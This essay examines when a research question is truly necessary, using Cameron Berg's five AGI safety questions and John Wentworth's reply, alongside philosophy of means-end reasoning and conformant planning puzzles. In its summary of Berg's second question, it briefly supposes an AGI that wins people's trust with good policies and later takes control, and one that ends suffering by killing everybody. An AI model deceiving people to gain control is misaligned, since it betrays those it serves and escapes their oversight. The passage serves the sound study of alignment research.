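# When a research agenda says a question must be answered: necessity and the burden of proof

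## The claim that a question must be answered, and the exchange that tested it

A fact can affect an outcome without anyone needing to know it. For example, whether a traveller can charge her phone in a foreign hotel depends on the shape of the sockets. If her adapter fits only one type of socket, she should look up the shape before she packs. If she has a universal adapter, the shape matters just as much, but she can charge her phone without knowing it in advance.

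People who plan research face the same distinction with more at stake. A research agenda sets out which questions a group or a field should work on, and why. The reasons can be modest. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends work on learning theory (the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn, and where it will fail to) because it helps people understand those failures and makes some problems easier to work on. A reader can accept this and still think the field would manage without the work. Other agendas make the much stronger claim that the whole venture will not go well unless somebody answers a particular question.

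Whoever makes the stronger claim is asserting a necessary condition, something without which a given result does not come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of needing the key to open a locked front door in the normal, non-violent way. A sufficient condition guarantees a result, as being an elephant guarantees having a trunk. The key is not sufficient for getting in, since somebody may have bolted the door from the inside. It is necessary only if we rule out violent methods, such as using a crowbar. A claim that a field must answer some question usually rests on a similar, often unstated, restriction on which ways of succeeding count.

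Researchers still have reasons to claim in an agenda that a question must be answered. When a field has few researchers and perhaps little time, they need to decide what to do first, and a question that nobody can skip takes priority over questions that would merely help. The claim can also make it easier to win a grant. In 2022 much of the work on the safety of advanced AI depended on a handful of philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and an applicant who can show that her question is indispensable no longer has to show that it beats every rival use of the money. In the case below, the most important motive was to unite researchers who disagree about methods, and even about what the problem is. They would still have a reason to work on the same questions if every method depended on the answers.

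### Berg's five questions

The case comes from research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Much of the safety research concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. This research is motivated by existential risk, the risk that an AGI pursuing something else could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

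Cameron Berg published *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research* (2022), a sequence of nine posts on the web forum LessWrong, while finishing a degree in cognitive science at Yale. He had already been through a training programme for alignment researchers. He started from a remark by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that the field was "preparadigmatic", meaning that its members had not yet agreed on what they were studying or how to study it. Berg divided a field's growth into three stages. People first work out what they want to understand, then which questions to ask about it, and then the answers. He offered to help with the first two stages and left the third to others. He hoped a shared list of questions would organize researchers' scattered efforts and make it easier for them to argue with one another.

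Three posts lead up to the list, five take one question each, and the last draws conclusions. The goal, as Berg defined it, was to minimize the existential risk from AGI, and he wrote that a research agenda "would need to answer correctly" these five questions in order to succeed:

1. What is the predicted architecture of the learning algorithm or algorithms that AGI will use?
2. What are the most likely bad outcomes of that architecture?
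3. What are the control proposals for minimizing those bad outcomes?
4. What are the proposals for implementing the control proposals?
5. What is the predicted timeline for the development of AGI?

Berg called the framework hierarchical because each question takes the answer to the previous one, or at least a best guess at it, as its input. The first question is about control. In *Question 1*, he argued that controlling a thing generally requires understanding how it works well enough to predict what it will do under various manipulations. He compared trying to control something without that understanding to a recurring dream in which he, a passenger, has to land a falling plane without knowing what any of the levers and dials are for. AGI did not exist, so researchers would have to work from predictions of it.

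Berg used "architecture" broadly, to cover how a system learns, how much it goes on learning after its release, and how intelligent it is. The system might learn from labelled examples (supervised learning), from rewards for its actions (reinforcement learning), or in some way that nobody has yet described. Berg set a low bar for AGI, counting anything that can efficiently achieve goals across a wide range of domains, so an artificial dolphin would qualify. One reader objected that most people in AI would call supervised and reinforcement learning different types of system, or different problems, and would keep "architecture" for things like a deep neural network. The word soon caused trouble between Berg and Wentworth too.

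*Question 2* shows how the dangers to look for change if the best guess is a system that keeps learning after its release, as a human brain does. Researchers have one finished state to make safe if a system stops learning at release, but if it keeps learning, they have to make safe a vast number of states that it might later reach, presumably before release. Berg granted that some dangers, above all misalignment, would arise under any architecture. A system told to end suffering might do it by killing everybody, which he classed as the right goal pursued in the wrong way. Another might run excellent economic policies to win people's trust and later take control of them, which is the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. But he argued that two systems that learn differently might show the same dangerous tendency and need different remedies.

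Question 3 covers the remedies. In this scheme, a control proposal is a way to prevent particular bad outcomes in a particular kind of system. Berg's examples include training a system to imitate people and building something like human social cognition into it. Question 4 asks how to get laboratories, firms and lone programmers to use the best of these proposals. Berg thought laws would help but would not be enough. He described a trade-off in which the more a proposal costs the people who have to adopt it, the more public pressure it takes to make them do so. For example, companies would have needed far less persuading to go green if somebody had invented a cheap device that fitted any exhaust pipe and made greenhouse gases harmless.

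Berg marked the timeline question as an exception to the pattern. According to *Question 5*, it sets the deadline for all the other questions and does not take the answer to question 4 as its input. The deadline rests on the assumption that people need to solve the control problem before AGI arrives. Berg recognized that this assumption would weaken if AGI were likely to be harmless by default, and he argued briefly that it is not. He proposed making the estimate by asking how many major breakthroughs remain, whether each will speed up or slow down the next, and how long the nearest one will take. He used chess to explain the estimate's purpose. The rules and the aim are the same with or without a clock, but a player who is short of time cannot search as many moves and has to choose better where to look.

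Berg said several times that he was not claiming the five answers together would be sufficient for safety. It is less clear how strongly he claimed they were necessary. When he introduced the list, he wrote that an agenda that neglected the questions would "probably" not be viable. In the closing post, he dropped the "probably" and wrote that there is no future in which the research succeeds without answers to them, which he called the boldest claim of the sequence.

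### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied in a comment under the post that introduced the list. He wrote that he thought none of the five questions needed an answer.

Wentworth spent the most effort on the architecture question. The laws of thermodynamics limit every possible heat engine, and an engineer can apply them without knowing an engine's design. Wentworth hoped for a similar theory of agents that would hold for any strongly optimizing system, because he took the alignment problem to be a general feature of strong optimization. The details of a particular architecture would then be irrelevant. They would also go out of date, since he estimated that a new architecture displaced the old one about every five years. He pointed out that Berg's own treatment of question 2 already contained most of these considerations and lacked only the conclusion that one might not need to know the architecture.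 He thought the question could do actual harm as a guide for research.

He said the same of questions 2 and 3 taken together. He thought that listing the likely failures and devising a defence against each would leave one open to any failure not on the list. He preferred to work out what one wants and find a strategy that systematically achieves it, which would exclude whole classes of failure, including ones nobody had imagined.

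Wentworth granted that implementation came closest to being necessary, because people will have to implement something at some point. But he expected that to be fairly easy once anyone knew what to implement, so even a question that somebody must eventually answer might not be worth much thought in advance. Berg disagreed completely, citing the incentives of the people in charge of an AGI and the cost of the proposals to them. The two seem to have been discussing different things. Wentworth's remarks about tractable mathematics fit the problem of turning a theory into a working system, whereas Berg was mainly asking how to get other people to adopt the result. Berg had not yet published the post that would have made this clear.

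Wentworth thought timelines were nearly irrelevant to his own plans, because he would take whichever route to aligned AI was probably the shortest, however much time there was. The usual counterargument is that researchers should switch to some desperate long shot if time is very short. He replied that one has to multiply the chance that the long shot works by the chance that AGI is that close, and he expected the product almost never to favour switching. He knew that others would disagree, but thought that the existence of a coherent view on which timelines hardly matter was enough to undermine the claim that everyone must estimate them. *Enough about AI timelines*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers to choose a course of action that holds up on any timeline, and a commenter objected that narrower estimates would be "incredibly useful". That may well be true, but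 it is a much weaker claim than Berg's.

Wentworth praised Berg for seeing that the questions behind a paradigm have to be necessary, since that is what allows the paradigm to carry over between people who work in different ways. But he objected that Berg seemed to have started from one approach and looked for the questions crucial to it. He thought Berg should have compared many approaches and, for each question, tried to find one that avoided it.

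Berg called this uncharitable. He said he had talked to many safety researchers, and that every approach he had encountered dealt with architectures, bad outcomes and control in some form. He asked for a counterexample. He also compared alignment to dog training. Some methods may work on every breed, but Afghan hounds are reportedly much harder to train than golden retrievers and may need something extra. Berg could not see why Wentworth was confident that different kinds of AGI would not differ in the same way. Wentworth guessed that the hounds need more of the same training, but said the point hardly mattered. He argued that he did not have to be confident of anything, because it was Berg who had claimed that researchers must know the architecture.

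As a counterexample, Wentworth offered most of the strategies in the general cluster of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for theoretical work on alignment. Berg asked for one that ran from start to finish without involving his questions. Wentworth rejected that condition, arguing that nobody yet understood the problem well enough to write such a plan and that anything that looked like one was probably leaving out the hard parts. So the thread produced neither a complete route to safe AGI that avoids the five questions nor an argument that no such route exists.

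Berg accepted Wentworth's test for necessity, under which a question is not necessary if people could, without answering it, get to the point where AGI is no longer a serious threat. He then restated his claim as one about probability, saying that people who fail to think about one or more of the questions have a close to zero chance of success. This replaced "answer correctly" with the much lighter demand to "think about" the questions, and neither man remarked on the change. Berg added that he would need hindsight to be comfortable saying outright that a question had been necessary, and asked Wentworth to read the rest of the sequence before judging it. They did not reach agreement. One reader who had finished the sequence sided with Berg, and suspected that Wentworth disliked the list because he believed alignment would first require a scientific revolution, which would make any specific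 question about AGI premature.

Much of their disagreement was about what makes a question necessary and who has to prove it, which had little to do with AI. Berg at one point called the need for his questions "basically tautological", while Wentworth treated it as a substantive claim that one good alternative could overturn. Berg tended to defend a question by showing that its subject affects the outcome, and Wentworth kept answering that researchers may not need to know everything that affects the outcome. Berg thought "probably necessary" was what he had meant from the start, though someone who had taken the original claim at full strength could fairly see it as a retreat. Each man also thought the burden of proof was on the other. Berg wanted to know how Wentworth could be so sure that the details of an architecture were only noise, and Wentworth held that anyone who says "must" has to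 show that there is no alternative.

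## What it means for a question to be necessary

In the comments under *Paradigm building the hierarchical question framework*, the post that introduced the five questions, Berg and Wentworth agreed on a test for necessity but disagreed about every question on the list. The test asks whether people could succeed without answering the question. It doesn't specify which possibilities count or what qualifies as an answer, and they interpreted both differently.

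A path is one complete way of reaching a goal G. A question Q is strictly necessary for G, relative to a set of paths, if every path in the set includes an answer to Q. One path in the set without an answer to Q is enough to refute the claim that Q is strictly necessary.

Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2007), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, worked out the same idea for actions. They represented the world as a set of states, with actions leading from one state to another. An action is a necessary means to an end if at least one path leads from the present state to the end and every such path includes the action. In their example, a footrace begins when the starter's pistol goes off, and the pistol is not yet loaded. Loading and then firing it is a necessary means to starting the race, even if the starter does other things in between. It is not sufficient, because the pistol sometimes misfires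 and she might unload it before she pulls the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues require that at least one path reaches the end because otherwise every question would count as necessary whenever the goal is unattainable. Suppose that nobody can make AGI safe, whatever they do. Then it is true that every path to safety includes answers to Berg's five questions, but only because there are no such paths. The same is true of any other question, however irrelevant. So anyone who claims that a question is necessary, in a sense worth caring about, is also claiming that the goal is attainable.

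### The five blanks

The definition requires us to specify five things: the goal, the available paths, what counts as an answer, who must have it, and by when. Berg's architecture question, which asks how AGI will learn, can be necessary or unnecessary depending on how we specify each of them.

Berg's stated goal was to minimize the existential risk from AGI. Taken literally, this means getting the risk as low as possible. Any question whose answer would lower the risk further, in a way that nothing else could, is then necessary, because a path that leaves it unanswered does not reach the minimum. Berg often defends a question by showing that its subject affects the outcome, and on this reading that argument is nearly valid. But he also accepted Wentworth's test, which requires only that AGI stop being a serious threat. A path can pass that test while many useful questions remain open.

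Which questions are necessary also depends on whether the goal is to have a safe AGI or only to avoid a catastrophe. A lasting worldwide ban on building AGI would prevent the catastrophe without anyone having to predict how AGI would learn, but it would not produce a safe AGI. One commenter wanted researchers to aim for good outcomes as well as the absence of bad ones. Berg replied that researchers could consider their venture successful as long as they avoided the existential risks. The commenter's goal is harder to reach, so fewer paths lead to it, and more questions may need to be answered on every path.

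Most disputes about necessity are about which paths are available. Hughes and colleagues mention that somebody could perhaps kill a seagull by ricocheting a bullet off a church bell, but they would not count this as a realistic way to kill seagulls. If we count every barely possible path, almost no research question is necessary, since AGI might turn out harmless by luck, whereas nearly everything in a researcher's plan is necessary if we count only the paths that resemble it. The definition does not specify where to draw the line between these extremes.

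Some requirements are firmer than others. Lewiński (2014), in *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation*, illustrates this with an academic conference in Amsterdam. Anyone who wants to present there has to be in Amsterdam in early July, because that is part of what presenting there means. A rule also requires speakers to pay a fee, unless the organizers invited them. Other requirements depend on a speaker's circumstances, so one speaker may have to start saving a year in advance, while another has to fill out a form for a travel subsidy. People do change rules and circumstances, but they won't find a way around a requirement that is part of what the goal means. Berg's claims about architecture and timelines look like claims about circumstances, although he sometimes defended them as if they followed from the meaning of the goal.

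Gomes (2009), in *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?*, also argues that necessity is absolute only when the connection is logical, and that causal necessity holds within a range of circumstances that speakers usually leave unstated. For example, a woman who says that her pulse goes above 100 only if she does heavy exercise is not thinking of adrenaline injections, and bringing them up would be pedantic. Raising such exceptions is less pedantic in research, because finding them is a large part of what researchers do.

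Berg's hierarchy raises a further difficulty about paths to safety. Suppose safety requires remedies, remedies require knowing the bad outcomes, and knowing the bad outcomes requires knowing the architecture. It follows that safety requires knowing the architecture if each link holds on every path to safety, but it may not follow if the links hold only as things stand now. Hughes and colleagues found a formal version of this problem. In their system, doing one thing can involve doing a second, and the second can at present involve a third, without the first involving the third, because an earlier step can open up an option that does not exist yet. For example, the only working method of finding a system's dangerous tendencies might require knowledge of its architecture. If somebody then develops a method that does not, a path to safety can answer the bad outcomes question without answering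 the architecture question.

The remaining blanks concern the answer itself. A field may need an answer that most of its members can do without, just as a hospital needs to know the right dose of a drug though not every surgeon works it out. The answer might also come from outside the field. The engineers who build an AGI will presumably know what learning algorithm they used, even if no safety researcher predicted it. Whether that would be soon enough depends on the last blank, which is when somebody must have the answer.

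### From "answer correctly" to "think about"

Berg changed what counts as an answer when he moved from "answer correctly" to "think about", and he also worded the requirement in other ways. In the summary of his sequence, he described the five questions as ones that "seem like they must be answered". In the post that lists them, he followed "answer correctly" with a sentence that begins "In other words", in which he warned only against an agenda that "neglects" the questions.

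The claim that an agenda must answer a question correctly is different from the claim that it must not neglect the question, and a counterexample to one may not refute the other. Suppose a team predicts that AGI will learn from labelled examples and designs a remedy accordingly. The AGI turns out to learn from rewards, but the remedy works anyway. This team succeeded despite answering the architecture question incorrectly, which refutes the first claim but not the second, since the team took the question seriously.

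Suppose a team spends an afternoon on the architecture question, decides that its method will work on any architecture, and never returns to the subject. If the team succeeds, one could argue that it neglected the question, but it still thought about it. Similarly, Wentworth had already written several paragraphs about architecture when Berg asked him for a counterexample, so his own plans could not have served as one under the "think about" version. To refute that version, somebody would have to succeed without ever thinking about the question, which gets harder once the question is on a published list.

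Each restatement makes the claim easier to defend but rules out fewer ways of working. A reader who finds it obvious that researchers must think about a question still needs a reason to believe that they must answer it correctly.

### Having to do something, and having good reason to

Philosophers have long studied arguments that go from a goal to something a person must do. Hughes and colleagues take their standard example from Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher who wrote about it in 1963. A man wants to make a hut habitable, and it will not become habitable unless he heats it, so he must heat it. Von Wright thought that such premises are logically connected to the action, so if the man does not heat the hut, either he did not really want it to be habitable or he did not think that heating it was necessary.

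That seems too strong, since people also forget things and put them off. But it explains why a claim of necessity is attractive in a research agenda. A reader who shares the goal and believes the claim can hardly say that the work can wait for someone else or should never happen.

Few goals are like the hut, however. Lewiński quotes the philosopher John Searle's objection that there are generally lots of means to any end, "many of them ridiculous". Anthony Kenny's account in *Practical Inference* (1966) suits the ordinary case better. He holds that people who reason about what to do are looking for a plan good enough to satisfy their wants. The man wants a habitable hut, and lighting the stove would make it habitable, so he decides to light the stove. This is a textbook fallacy as an argument about what is true, because the hut might become habitable in some other way. It is still a sensible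 way to arrive at a plan, because he only needs a means that suffices.

Sufficiency cannot be the only test, though. Lewiński points out that parents who need to save money could do so by no longer feeding their children. He thinks choosing a means is justified when nobody has offered better reasons for doing something else. He adds that many of the means people argue about are neither necessary nor sufficient. Solar plants, for example, would not cut greenhouse gas emissions enough by themselves, and there are other ways to cut emissions, but building them may still be a good idea as part of a larger plan. He calls such means conducive. I suspect most research questions are conducive in this sense, and an agenda can recommend them on that basis without claiming they are indispensable.

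Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of claim. Linguists call sentences like "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train" anankastic conditionals. Kjell Johan Sæbø, who made the example famous in *Necessary Conditions in a Natural Language* (2001), argued that "have to" in such sentences depends on the goal inside the if-clause. The sentence is true if you take the A train in all the relevant situations in which you get to Harlem. Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou, in *What to Do If You Want to Go to Harlem* (2005), compared "have to" with "ought to". If a slower line also goes to Harlem, perhaps you ought to take the A train, but you don't have to. Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer, in *Anankastic Conditionals Are Just Conditionals* (2016), replied that these sentences need no special rule if "want" means a preference that actually guides what the person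 does.

Whichever account is right, whether the sentence is true depends on what the speaker is assuming. Somebody who says you "have to" take the A train may be assuming you also want to arrive before dinner. Likewise, a researcher who says the field has to answer a question may be assuming the field also wants to succeed cheaply, or with existing methods. Without these assumptions, it may be true only that you ought to take the train, or that the field ought to answer the question.

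### What the answer does on the path

Even if every path to safe AGI includes an answer to the architecture question, we still don't know whether the answer helps anyone get there. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar". Lambert may be a lively contributor who makes every seminar good, in which case his presence is a reason why it was good. Or he may just have a knack for spotting which seminars will be good, in which case his presence is only a reason for thinking it was good. The entry distinguishes both from a purely logical relation, in which one statement follows from another but neither explains the other.

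A claim that a question is necessary can be read as logical, causal or evidential. On the logical reading, the answer is part of the goal. If the goal is to build an AGI that its makers understand, they must by definition answer some questions about how it works. On the causal reading, the answer helps to bring about success. Berg had this reading in mind when he compared uncontrolled AGI to a plane whose levers the passenger does not understand. On the evidential reading, the answer is only a sign of success. Anyone who has built a safe AGI will probably know its architecture, but they may know it because they built it.

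Gomes would call knowledge of this last kind a necessary effect. If we are sure to celebrate when John wins the race, then our celebrating is a necessary condition of his having won, in the sense that he cannot have won if we are not celebrating. But starting the celebration would not help him win. Similarly, the fact that successful researchers always end up answering a question gives them a reason to work on it only if answering it helps them succeed.

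### Questions too general to guide anyone

Berg called the need for his questions "basically tautological". He argued that if we want to avoid futures in which AGI does bad things, we need to think, before the deadline, about avoiding the bad things that AGI might do.

This is not quite a tautology, because a family that lives far from the sea avoids shipwreck without ever thinking about shipwrecks. Avoiding bad outcomes requires, by definition, only that they do not happen. To conclude that we need to think about them, Berg has to add an empirical claim, which may well be true, that they will not be avoided by accident or as a side effect of something else.

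The questions also change in the course of the argument. In his reply to Wentworth, Berg described the architecture question as the need to understand "what we mean when we say AGI". It is hard to see how anyone could do AGI safety research without meaning something by "AGI", so this version is about as easy to defend as a necessity claim can be. But it gives researchers very little to do. The version about learning algorithms would give many people work, and it is the one Wentworth disputed. Another commenter also disputed it, asking what an architecture is and which sort matters. Berg defended the breadth of his list, calling the five questions "the most general questions I could imagine guiding the field".

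A theory of questions from linguistics shows why a more general question is more likely to be necessary. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, in *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984), treated a question as a partition of all the possibilities into groups that do not overlap. A complete answer picks out one of the groups. Suppose that AGI will learn from labelled examples, from rewards, or in some other way, and that it either will or will not keep learning after its release. A question about both matters divides the possibilities into six groups. The more general question of whether AGI will keep learning after its release divides them into only two.

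Anyone who knows which of the six groups is right also knows which of the two is right. Groenendijk and Stokhof would say that the six-way question entails the two-way question. So if every path to safety includes an answer to the six-way question, every path also includes an answer to the two-way one. The reverse does not hold, because a path might settle whether AGI keeps learning but not how it learns. A necessary question therefore stays necessary when its groups are merged, and merging can also make a question necessary that wasn't before.

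If we keep merging, we end up with a single group. The question of whether AGI will either keep learning or not has only one possible answer, which every path includes and from which nobody learns anything. Similarly, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Are Converse Relations* notes that a tautology is a necessary condition for every proposition, because every proposition entails it. Hughes and colleagues show that necessity can be nearly empty for actions too. If only a limited number of actions might achieve an end, then doing one or another of them is a necessary means to it. That is true of the hut and of AGI, but it doesn't help us choose which action to take.

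On the partition account, a chemist who works out the complete structure of a compound has also settled whether it contains nitrogen, even if she never asked. The nitrogen question may be strictly necessary for her purposes, but putting it on her agenda would be pointless because the work she is already doing will answer it. Such cases also complicate the comparison between Berg's versions of his claim. Someone who answers a question as a by-product of other work has answered it correctly without thinking about it, so requiring people to "think about" a question is weaker than requiring them to answer it correctly only when they get their answers by looking for them.

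A specific question can still be necessary. Anyone who wants to calculate pi to a hundred decimal places has to find the hundredth digit, because the goal itself is specific. Safety from AGI is a broad goal, so only broad requirements follow from its meaning. To show that a specific question is necessary for a broad goal, one needs facts about the paths to it, and other people can dispute those facts.

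### Measuring triviality

Social scientists have faced the same problem, because they often claim that one thing is necessary for another, such as a revolution or a war. In *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz distinguished whether a condition is necessary from whether it is trivially necessary. A condition is trivial if it is present in practically every case, whether or not the outcome occurs. Goertz later developed measures of how trivial a condition is. For conditions that are either present or absent, the basic idea is to count how many of the cases without the outcome also lacked the condition.

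The following table applies the idea to 100 imaginary research programmes, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed.

| Condition | Successes with the condition | Failures with the condition | Share of failures without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers had oxygen | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0% | 20% |
| They discussed what could go wrong | 20 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 10% | 22% |
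| They found the cause of the main fault | 20 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 88% | 67% |

All three conditions were present in every success, so we can distinguish them only by looking at the failures. Every failed programme had oxygen, so oxygen does not explain why some programmes failed. Most of the failed programmes also discussed what could go wrong, so knowing that a programme did this barely raises its chance of success above the overall 20%. Finding the cause of the main fault distinguishes successes from failures much better, since 70 of the 80 failures lacked it. Even this does not prove that finding the cause produced the successes, because the programmes that found it may also have had better staff.

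The result depends on which cases we count. Suppose we add 400 failed programmes in which nobody discussed what could go wrong. The share of failures without such discussion rises from 10% to 85%, so a condition that looked nearly trivial now looks important, even though the original programmes have not changed. The choice of cases matters here, just as the choice of paths does in the definition of strict necessity.

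AGI safety has no finished successes to put in such a table, so nobody can calculate these figures for Berg's questions. But one can still ask which existing plans lack the condition. Wentworth's plan meets it if researchers only have to think about architecture, and so presumably does the plan of anyone who has read Berg's post. If they have to predict the architecture correctly, Wentworth's plan does not meet the condition, and he and Berg could argue about whether it must therefore fail.

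## Facts that affect the outcome and facts that must be known beforehand

Wentworth objected to Berg that a factor can affect how AGI turns out without researchers having to know it in advance. The shape of the sockets is such a factor for the traveller with a universal adapter, and her luggage lets us state the point exactly. Let s be a state of the world, here the shape of the hotel's sockets, and let a be an action, here packing a particular adapter. Two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

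- One for each: for every state there is some action that works in it, or ∀s ∃a (a works in s).
- One for all: there is some action that works in every state, or ∃a ∀s (a works in s).

If one action works in every state, then every state has an action that works in it, but the reverse does not follow. Suppose hotels use three shapes of socket and a shop sells three adapters, each fitting one shape. No adapter fits all three, so the traveller has to find out which shape her hotel uses. If the shop starts selling a universal adapter, she no longer needs to know. If the hotel has no electricity, no adapter works, so knowing the socket shape doesn't help and she needs a new option, such as a spare battery.

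So the traveller needs to know the socket shape only if no single adapter fits every shape. Even then, she might pick the right adapter by luck, but she can't be sure of charging her phone without knowing the shape. A claim that people must know some fact therefore usually assumes that they need to achieve their goal reliably. She also needs to know only enough to choose an adapter. If there are three shapes and one adapter fits two of them, she only needs to find out whether her hotel uses the third.

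### The bomb in the toilet

In 1987, Drew McDermott published a puzzle about this that is now standard among people who write planning programs. Two packages look alike, and one contains a bomb. Dunking the bomb in a toilet disarms it. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) uses versions of the puzzle to test a program that plans without observing anything.

In the simplest version, the agent can dunk as many packages as she likes. No single dunk is sure to work, but the sequence "dunk package 1, then dunk package 2" works wherever the bomb is. The bomb's location determines which dunk works, but she never has to learn it.

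Stone (1998), in *Abductive Planning with Sensing*, denies that a single dunk of whichever package has the bomb is a plan, because she cannot choose to carry it out. On his account, a plan needs a concrete action that the agent knows will lead to the goal. "Dunk package 1" picks out a concrete action for anyone, but "dunk the one with the bomb" does so only for someone who already knows where the bomb is.

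One can also look for a decision where the puzzle requires none. In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins (1996) reported that their program Cassandra could not solve the puzzle because it could find only plans that involve deciding between courses of action.

Now suppose that dunking a package clogs the toilet, and that a clogged toilet takes no more packages, so the agent gets only one dunk. She has to know which package holds the bomb before she starts, because dunking the right one would work but no single plan works for both cases. If she can also flush the toilet to clear it, as in Smith and Weld's tests, she can dunk one package, flush, and dunk the other. She again doesn't need to know where the bomb is, because flushing undoes the side effect that limited her to one attempt.

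In *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge*, Goldman and Boddy (1996) gave the agent a way to detect the bomb instead. Their toilet holds only one package. The agent inspects package 1, dunks it if it contains the bomb, and otherwise dunks package 2. She has to know which package contains the bomb by the time she dunks, but she can make the plan and begin to follow it without knowing.

A light on the bomb that goes out once it is safe would be much less useful. If the first dunk clogs the toilet for good, she learns from the light whether she chose correctly only when it is too late to choose again. If she can flush, she would succeed without the light, though it might let her skip the second dunk.

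| What the agent can do | Plan that is sure to work | When she must know where the bomb is |
|---|---|---|
| Dunk repeatedly | Dunk both packages | Never |
| Dunk once | None without the location | Before she starts |
| Dunk, flush and dunk again | Dunk, flush, dunk | Never |
| Inspect a package, then dunk once | Inspect, then dunk the one with the bomb | After inspecting, before dunking |
| Dunk once, then see whether it worked | None without the location | Before she starts |

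Smith and Weld call a plan like dunking both packages conformant, meaning that it has no branches, uses no observations, and succeeds whichever of the possible states is the real one. Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, give an equivalent test for cases where only the starting state is uncertain. The same sequence of actions must reach the goal from every possible starting state, each checked separately. The plan with the inspection is contingent, meaning that its later steps depend on what the agent observes.

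A conformant plan lets the agent ignore one fact by relying on others. She still has to know that there are only two packages, that water disarms the bomb, and that flushing clears the toilet. Sometimes she can manage with even less knowledge. *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space* (Bonet and Geffner, 2000) includes a version in which a dunk may or may not clog the toilet. For six packages, the program found an 11-step plan, no longer than when every dunk clogs the toilet, presumably because flushing each time covers both possibilities.

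Knowledge can be useful even when it isn't strictly necessary. With eight packages, dunking and flushing takes 15 steps. Bonet and Geffner calculate that an agent with a detector needs 5.4 steps on average if the bomb is equally likely to be in any package, since she can inspect them one at a time and then dunk only the right one. The saving measures the value of the information and would be a good reason to buy the detector.

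### Ways to do without a fact

Dunking every package covers each possibility in turn, whereas sterilizing a surgical instrument, in Smith and Weld's example, makes its earlier condition irrelevant. It may be hard to tell whether the instrument is sterile but easy to sterilize it. Somebody who sterilizes it without checking ends up with a sterile instrument either way and never learns whether it was sterile before. Weld, Anderson and Smith (1998), in *Extending Graphplan to Handle Uncertainty & Sensing Actions*, built a planner that distinguishes actions that reveal a fact, such as testing the instrument, from actions that change one, such as sterilizing it.

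Covering every possibility works only if the measures are compatible. Smith and Weld imagine a patient who has one of several diseases, but nobody can determine which. A combination of drugs that treats all of them would be a conformant plan if the drugs do not interact badly. Bonet and Geffner tested a harsher problem, in which the right medicine cures the patient and the wrong one kills him. Even if every disease has a cure, the doctor can't try all the cures, so he needs a diagnosis first.

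Researchers who study schedules distinguish three grades of plan that make the timing of knowledge precise. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, considered plans in which the outside world decides how long some steps take. Sumic and Vidal (2024), in *A More Efficient and Informed Algorithm to Check Weak Controllability*, define the grades as follows:

- A plan is strongly controllable if one fixed schedule works whatever the uncertain durations turn out to be. This is one for all.
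- It is dynamically controllable if the agent can choose the time of each step from what she has observed so far, and still succeed whatever happens later.
- It is weakly controllable if every combination of durations has some schedule that works. This is one for each, and the agent can make use of it only if somebody tells her the durations before she settles the schedule.

Every strongly controllable plan is also dynamically controllable, and every dynamically controllable plan is also weakly controllable. The agent needs advance knowledge when a plan is weakly but not dynamically controllable.

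For example, suppose a truck takes between 60 and 90 minutes to reach a warehouse, depending on traffic. If the crew has to start unloading within 40 minutes of its arrival, they can start 95 minutes after it leaves. This works for both the fastest and the slowest trip, so they never need to know how long the truck took. If the cargo is frozen and they have to start within five minutes, no fixed start time works, but they can wait at the door and start when they see the truck.

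Now suppose they must also switch on a cold room between 30 and 35 minutes before the truck arrives. For the fastest journey, they would have to do this 25 to 30 minutes after the truck leaves, and for the slowest, 55 to 60 minutes after. They can't work out the journey time from anything they see at the warehouse, so they need to know it beforehand.

The traffic is equally uncertain in all three cases. The cases differ in how closely the crew have to match their actions to the truck's arrival, and in whether they have to act before or after it. If the driver phones when he is 40 minutes away, the crew can learn what they need from his call. If they can afford to run the cold room all day, they don't need to know when the truck will arrive.

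Even knowledge that people need beforehand may not be needed very early. Sumic and Vidal give the example of a health service that plans a week of visits to patients' rooms before it knows which teams will make them. Each day, managers assign the next day's teams, and only then can they predict how long the visits will take. They need the durations before the day starts, but not when they draw up the weekly plan.

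These differences determine what work a question on a research agenda requires. If people can learn the answer along the way, they may not need a forecast, but they do need a way to learn it in time, like the detector or the driver's phone call. Building that may itself take years.

### When advance knowledge is necessary

Suppose each state has some action that works, but no single action works in all of them. Someone who does not know the state can still try the actions in turn, take several together, or wait for more information. If none of these approaches is reliable, and no other approach works regardless of the state, she must know the state beforehand to be sure of success.

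Trying actions in turn fails if only one attempt is possible, as when the first dunk clogs the toilet for good, or if a wrong attempt does something irreversible, like giving a patient the wrong medicine. Taking several measures together may cost too much, or the measures may interfere with one another, as drugs sometimes do. Waiting fails if the feedback comes too late, like the light on the bomb, or if preparation takes so long that it must begin before there is anything to see, as with the cold room.

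None of these conditions makes advance knowledge necessary by itself. A crew whose preparations take a long time cannot wait, but it does not need a forecast if it can run its cold room all day. Someone with only one attempt does not need to know the socket type beforehand if they have a universal adapter. Similarly, even if humanity will get only one try at building AGI safely, that alone does not mean anyone has to know the architecture in advance. One would also have to argue that no remedy, or practical combination of remedies, suits all the likely architectures, and that researchers will find out which architecture they face too late to choose a remedy.

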